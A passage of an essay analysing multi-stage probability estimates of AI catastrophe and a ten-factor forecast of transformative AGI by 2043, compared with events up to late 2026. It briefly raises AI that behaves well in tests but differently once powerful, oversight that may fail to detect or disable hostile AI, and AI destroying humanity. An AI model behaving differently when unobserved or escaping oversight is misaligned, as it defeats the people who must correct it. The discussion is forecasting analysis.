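The comparison between AI safety and image generators, mentioned earlier, comes from a fictional dialogue on LessWrong. In it, Simplicia asks Doomimir, a pessimist, how he knows that his warning about two dozen changes isn't an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

Suppose, she says, that the true chance of success is 90% and someone divides success into 24 parts. If the parts were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.6%, which few people would feel comfortable writing down. She takes this as a sign that the parts aren't independent and that the division was a poor one for getting the right answer.

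Image generators succeeded because training one network on many pictures taught it about hands, birds and composition together. Simplicia adds that pleasing people arguably depends on giving the program the right aims, so the example isn't only about learning facts.

The example shows that different-sounding tasks can have a common solution, but not that Doomimir's two dozen changes have one. Simplicia's candidate is the tendency of trained networks to find simple patterns that carry over to new situations. Because of this tendency, an AI that behaves well in varied tests might keep behaving well when it is more powerful. If this has a 60% chance of working for nearly all the changes at once, the chance of success is close to 60%, however many changes there are. But the 60% estimate would need evidence, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about an AI that might have reasons to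 behave differently afterwards.

One commenter questioned whether there has to be a single decisive attempt. If people's ability to control AI improves along with AI itself, a system that would be uncontrollable today might be manageable by the time somebody builds it. In that case, the 24 changes might not arrive together. The commenter also thought this kind of control was as uncertain as making the AI safe, at least without a pause in AI development.

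### Four ways to survive

Philosophers have also estimated the risk by listing the ways humanity could survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

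- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

Each of the four is a layer of protection, and destruction requires all of them to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%.

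The probability of destruction is therefore 6,561 times as high for the pessimist as for the optimist, although their figures for each layer differ by a factor of only nine. The preprint mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is only about three times as high for the optimist. A hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success should get a probability of destruction between 32% and 81%. The preprint gives the lower figure as 24%, which would be correct for five layers.

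Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They argue that a reasonable person won't give the two plateaus together more than an 80% chance, which leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, that person must then be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is correct, but 75% isn't an extreme figure, and 90% confidence would lower the risk to 2%. They therefore have to show that 75% is too high, which they try to do by arguing that alignment and oversight both face serious difficulties.

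They say that focusing on survival puts the burden on optimists to explain how humanity will survive. Listing the ways to survive does make optimists say which one they are relying on, but the list may be incomplete. A missing way to survive would make the estimate of catastrophe too high, whereas Carlsmith's estimate would be too low if he left out ways for a catastrophe to happen. They mention several unusual ways to survive, including hostile AIs that keep one another in check, and suggest adding a further layer for anything else. If that layer has a 10% chance of working, it lowers the 6.25% estimate only to 5.6%.

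### Centuries of small risks

The figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. He asked about the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They also count it as destruction if AI destroys most of humanity or leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. In *Defending Alignment*, a published commentary on their argument, Svarc points out that both premises should be read with this period in mind.

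Their case against oversight relies largely on the long period it covers. Every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a person watching a screen or a switch that turns the AI off. Even a small chance of failure adds up if humanity takes it repeatedly. If the chance of destruction is 10% in each century, given survival until then, the total over twenty centuries is 88%.

But the total depends on whether the risk stays the same. If it starts at 10% and halves every century, the total never exceeds 19%, however long humanity lasts. Cappelen and colleagues respond to the hope that AI will help make AI safer by arguing that progress in safety won't always keep pace with progress in capability. They expect occasional dangerous periods, enough of which would eventually be fatal. This is plausible if such periods keep occurring and remain about equally dangerous, but that is a prediction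 about the distant future, and it doesn't follow from the number of centuries.

### Four layers that fail together

The 6.25% is correct only if each 50% is the chance that a layer works after the earlier ones have failed. Suppose instead that a forecaster considered each layer separately and gave it 50%. If the layers are independent, the chance that all four fail is still 6.25%. If they have the same 0.5 correlation as the six abilities in the earlier example, the chance rises to 20%.

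| Layer | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure, given earlier failures, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 67% |
| Alignment | 50% | 75% |
| Oversight | 50% | 80% |
| All four fail | 6.25% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 across all four layers more than triples the estimate, and if the layers always failed together it would be 50%. The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, but Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect some of the failures to occur together. For example, if AI systems and humans are competing for resources, the AI is less likely to have friendly goals and more likely to resist attempts to control it, so alignment and oversight would tend to fail in the same circumstances.

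Other layers may interfere with one another. In one hypothetical case, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Suppose the chance of a ban would have been 60% if the AI had destroyed the city, but is only 10% after the safety system works, and that without a ban the later AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity. The safety system then saves the city but raises the risk to humanity from 20% to 45%.

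This doesn't mean people should let accidents happen, and the paper says preventing any one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. It suggests making better use of the accidents and near misses that do occur. In its example, if people treated the near miss in 2030 as seriously as a real disaster, the chance of a ban would be 60% even though the city survived.

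## A ten-factor forecast of AGI, compared with events

A forecast of how AI will develop is easier to check than a forecast of catastrophe, because evidence about some of its parts arrives early. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that would have to happen, gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions.

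Their figure depends on a demanding definition of transformative AGI. It must be able to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less per human equivalent. That includes physical work, so it needs robots. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't count, and neither would a cheap one that could do office work but not plumbing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI within twenty years and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. Sanders later guessed that the chance by 2053 was about 3%, and said that AGI in a looser sense was much more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI.

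| Requirement | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
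| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The running-cost figure lowers the answer most. Without it, the product would be 2.5%. The last five figures are easy to misread. The 70% for wars means a 30% chance that a war delays transformative AGI past 2043 when it would otherwise have arrived in time, not a 30% chance of war. For depressions, the forecast assumes a 10% chance of a severe one within twenty years and about even odds that it would cause such a delay, which gives a 5% chance of delay.

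### Whether the framework is a trick

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included a section on whether their framework was a trick, in which they admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their ten figures is about 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%. They invited readers to substitute their own figures, but predicted that most would find it hard to get above 10%.

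They then considered two errors from Yudkowsky's list, overlooking alternative routes and using unconditional probabilities. On the first, they said they had kept the steps generic, so that none depended on a particular algorithm or design. Their one firm technical assumption, which they defended over many pages, was that the AI would run on ordinary electronic chips from very expensive factories.

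On the second, they said that several of their figures were quite different from the ones they would have given unconditionally. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023, and would already have very cheap, efficient chips. Conditioning lowered some other figures, because they thought such a world would face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though less from natural ones.

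This is a better defence than Silver could have given for his six stages. It shows that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew what to condition on, but they may still have adjusted each figure too little.

### From naming a fallacy to naming a number

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum soon brought up the multiple-stage fallacy. In a later discussion there comparing the forecast with *AI 2027*, one person made the same accusation. Another replied that the forecast contains no formal error because it explicitly uses conditional probabilities. To the second person, the accusation amounted to "I disagree with your probabilities", plus a guess about how the forecasters had gone wrong.

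The critic thought a 40% chance of fast learning and a 16% chance of running cheaply were both far too low if someone already had algorithms for transformative AGI, because companies would use the new AI to speed up research on software and chips.

Sanders had answered a similar point in 2023. He said that if training an early AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AGI can't help to build the computers needed for its own training. That is correct, but an expensive AGI could still help to make itself cheaper once it existed, and the 16% concerns that reduction in cost. Sanders agreed that weaker AIs would also help before AGI existed, but he expected them to continue the gradual acceleration that better software tools had already produced.

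The forecasters accepted a few of their critics' specific objections. One critic pointed out that the war figure relied heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made most of the best chips. If chip production had already grown massively, as the fifth requirement supposes, Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the figure might be too closely tied to where factories were in 2023. The forecasters had tried to condition properly, but here they clearly conditioned too little. Even so, raising the figure from 70% to 85% would bring the product only to about 0.5%.

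The same critic noticed that the list contains five events that could delay progress and none that could speed it up. A race between governments, an investment boom, or an expensive AGI that made scientific breakthroughs could each bring transformative AGI forward. If each of these three has an independent 5% chance of making transformative AGI arrive by the deadline when it would otherwise have missed it, the total probability rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it is still about 3%. One of the forecasters agreed that they hadn't assigned any probability to such events and said it was very reasonable to assign some. Their defence against the charge of ignoring alternative routes therefore holds for their choice of technology but not of disruptions.

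### Requirements that can make up for one another

Another critic objected that a surplus in one requirement can make up for a shortfall in another. The cost of running an AI is the price of computing multiplied by the amount it needs, so if chips are ten times cheaper, its algorithms can be ten times less efficient for the same total cost. Similarly, a very capable AI might manage with clumsy robots, though a less capable one would need better robots than anyone has built.

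The critic compared the forecast to adding five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. If the quantities are independent and follow bell curves, the total has a 50% chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above average is 1/32. Multiplying the five chances when only the total needs to be above average therefore gives an answer sixteen times too low.

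Sanders replied that the forecast used conditional probabilities throughout. That doesn't answer the objection, because 1/32 is the correct probability that all five are above average, and the mistake would be to require all five. His answer on running costs was better, since the forecast had averaged results over a wide range of possible computing needs. The critic accepted that this part of the objection had been unfair. The objection still applies to robots and chips, which the forecast treats as separate requirements even though how many of each are needed depends on how good the AI is.

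The definition also makes it wrong to quote the 0.4% as the chance of dangerous AI by 2043. The contest's organisers said they were really interested in the threat that advanced AI might pose to humanity, and an AI could be a threat without being cheap or having robots to do every manual job. Removing those two requirements and keeping the other figures raises the answer from 0.4% to about 4%, and removing the growth in chips and power as well raises it to 9%. These figures are rough because the later probabilities were conditional on the removed requirements being met.

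### The first five factors in late 2026

The forecast's deadline is seventeen years away, so for now we can only judge whether events since June 2023 support a higher probability for each factor than it received, a lower one, or neither.

**Algorithms (60%).** In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms or data for AGI. He pointed to easier problems, such as self-driving cars, that had taken longer than AI researchers predicted. Several critics thought existing algorithms might be enough, given more computing power.

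The *AI 2027* forecasters' latest range for the probability of AI that beats top experts before 2028 has a midpoint of 50%. Such an AI would need suitable algorithms, so a 60% chance of having them by 2043 would leave only ten percentage points for their discovery between 2028 and 2043. These forecasters expect faster progress than many others do, but even someone who only partly trusted their forecast would have reason to put the chance above 60%.

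The main evidence on the other side is that models still struggled with messy, complex real-world tasks, as the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports. It describes attempts to measure the problem, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The presenter counts the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Epoch's tests of models on its own work also suggest that they struggle with messy tasks. So progress on algorithms is ahead of the estimate, but nobody can yet treat success as certain.

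**Speed of learning (40%).** This factor puzzled many readers, since language models are already trained on far more text in a few months than a person can read in a lifetime. Sanders was thinking of skills that an AI has to learn by trial and error. A program can play millions of games of Go in simulation because a computer can reproduce the game exactly and determine who won, but nobody can simulate a class of nervous children well enough to train a swimming instructor. Running 10,000 copies at once helps only if they don't have to wait for the results of earlier attempts.

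Whether this is an obstacle depends on when the algorithms arrive. If they arrived in 2038, the AI would have about five years to learn nearly every job, so it would have to learn faster than people do. If they arrived in 2028, it would have fifteen years, longer than most people take to learn a trade. Sanders agreed that if AGI had existed in 2023, "this would not be a blocker". Evidence that raises the probability of the first factor should therefore raise the probability of this one too.

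There is less direct evidence on this factor, which is undecided. Sanders chose self-driving cars as the test of progress by 2030. If self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks, he would lower his estimate for AGI. Wide use across the United States but not elsewhere would leave it unchanged, and cars that quickly learned to drive in new countries would raise it a lot. It is not yet 2030, but models' trouble with running a shop suggests that learning from real experience is still hard.

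**Running cost (16%).** The forecast starts from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second. If a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, matching the lower figure would take 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour. Matching the higher figure would cost $2.5 million an hour. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour.

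If chips became a hundred times cheaper for the same work, the AI would also have to run on a hundredth or a thousandth of the brain's estimated computation. The forecast's range of possible requirements, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second, included that case but was centred on the brain estimate.

One critic checked that estimate against driving. If driving uses 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that it takes at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. Sanders answered that the cars were still much worse than people at handling unfamiliar places, and that driving as flexibly as a person might take far more computation. But he called the criticism a good argument and said he could be persuaded to lower the brain estimate. He thought lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would raise the final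 product to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

Language models have since made the brain estimate look like a less useful guide. A model that uses 10¹² operations to write each word, and writes 100 words a second, performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a millionth of the lower brain figure. Running it on the chip described above would cost about 25 cents an hour if the chip were fully occupied. Companies rarely publish how much computation their best models use, and it may be much more. But a model could use 100 times as much and still cost only about $25 an hour, and leading models now do expert-level work on many difficult tasks.

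Failures add to the cost. OpenAI's agents succeeded in a quarter of their attempts to write code that serves models. At that rate, if each attempt costs $5, each success costs $20, plus the cost of paying a person to find out which attempts worked. The definition also requires nearly all tasks to be affordable, including the hardest. Even so, 16% now looks too low, so this factor is ahead of the forecast.

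**Robots (60%).** Sanders argued that existing robots' bodies would be inadequate even if a human-level mind controlled them. As evidence, he noted that many people around the world would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly any employers were paying them to do so. This is a good argument because it separates the quality of the body from the quality of the mind.

Later success in getting language models to supervise a robot's controller, as in Anthropic's tests, therefore meets only half of the factor's requirements. It shows progress in control, but not that anyone can make durable robots cheaply and in very large numbers. The factor is undecided, though, because better AI may reduce how good the robot's hardware has to be.

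**Chips and power (46%).** The cheaper an AI is to run, the fewer chips it needs and the less chip production has to grow. At the highest permitted cost of $25 an hour, replacing one worker could take ten chips at $2.50 an hour each, so replacing 100 million workers would take a billion chips running at once. If one chip could do the work of ten people, ten million chips would be enough.

Money for that growth has been easier to find than some people expected. One forecaster reviewed their own predictions for 2025 and found them slightly too optimistic about benchmark scores but much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. However, the ten-factor forecast requires enough production for nearly the whole economy, and revenue doesn't remove the limits on how fast people can build factories and power stations. This factor is also undecided, though its probability should rise somewhat if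 running costs are lower than expected.

### The five possible disruptions

None of the five disruptions had derailed AI by late 2026, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up. But the forecast gave a 62% chance that at least one would derail AI over twenty years, most of which are still to come. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, three and a half years without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%.

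Even that is probably too generous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected transformative AGI, if it came at all, to arrive close to the deadline, so a delay of a few years would make it late. On their account, the last years before the deadline are the dangerous ones, and a quiet start is little evidence of how they will go.

Regulation could still tighten as AI becomes more powerful, and a war or depression could begin in any year. AI may help people detect natural outbreaks, but it may also help someone engineer a pandemic. For the delay caused by AI itself, the forecasters imagined an expensive superintelligent AI that warns people to slow down for everyone's safety. Nobody has built such a system, so the 90% estimate can't yet be compared with events.

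| Factor | Estimate in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Ahead |
| Speed of learning | 40% | Undecided |
| Running cost | 16% | Ahead |
| Robots | 60% | Undecided |
| Chips and power | 46% | Undecided |
| Regulation | 70% | Undecided |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | Undecided |
| War | 70% | Undecided |
| Pandemics | 90% | Undecided |
| Depressions | 95% | Undecided |

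### One trend behind several factors

In 2023 Sanders thought that he and the critic who compared the forecast to five random quantities disagreed most about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. If it did so faster than he expected, he said, the forecast's conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent". He doubted this would happen, at least before AI was close to transformative. OpenAI then had about 400 employees, and automating half their work would make them as productive as 800, which he didn't consider a dramatic change. The company could already have hired more people, and researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

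METR's estimate suggests that the effect has arrived earlier than that. If AI caused most of a doubling in one company's rate of progress, better algorithms are already producing even better ones, and may also be lowering costs and shortening training. A doubling is far short of explosive growth, and the scarcity of computers that Sanders describes may still limit progress. But the estimate supports the critics' view that the first three factors, and to some extent the fifth, follow one underlying trend.

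Such evidence bears on the individual figures and the links between them, but it can't show whether 0.4% was the right forecast. If transformative AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2043, a forecaster who gave it a 7% chance will have been nearly as right as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because that forecaster gave the result a 93% chance and they gave it 99.6%. If it has arrived, the same forecaster will have given it more than seventeen times the probability they did, though none of them will have expected it.

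A low figure for running costs also doesn't prove that multiplying was a mistake. Someone who believed the same estimate of the brain's computing power could have made the same error in a single overall guess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said the result was much lower than their intuition would have suggested, which is one sign that the method affected the answer, but it doesn't show whether the result or their intuition was closer to the truth.

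### Raising three of the figures

Raising three of the probabilities to 80%, one after another, shows how much the result depends on the factors that critics questioned most. These are the probabilities of fast learning, of cheap operation, and of enough chips and power. The 80% values are illustrations, not measurements of conditions in 2026.

| Figures used | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
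|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.4% |
| Fast learning raised from 40% to 80% | 0.8% |
| Cheap running also raised from 16% to 80% | 4% |
| Chips and power also raised from 46% to 80% | 7% |

The three changes together multiply the overall probability by about 17, and the change to running cost alone multiplies it by five. Also raising the probability for algorithms from 60% to 90% would bring the total to 10%, the level that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought readers would struggle to exceed. A reader can reach 10% without treating any of the ten requirements as certain.

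But even certainty about fast learning, low running costs and sufficient chips would give only about 14%, the product of the other seven figures. A much higher forecast requires more optimism about robots or about avoiding disruptions. The disruptions may not be independent of the other factors. A war that delays progress by five years would make an AI due in 2041 miss the deadline, but not one due in 2035. Sanders himself said that disruptions would matter much less if transformative AGI turned out to be easy. If earlier progress halved the 62% chance of derailment, the 7% would become about 13%, even with the robot estimate left at 60%.
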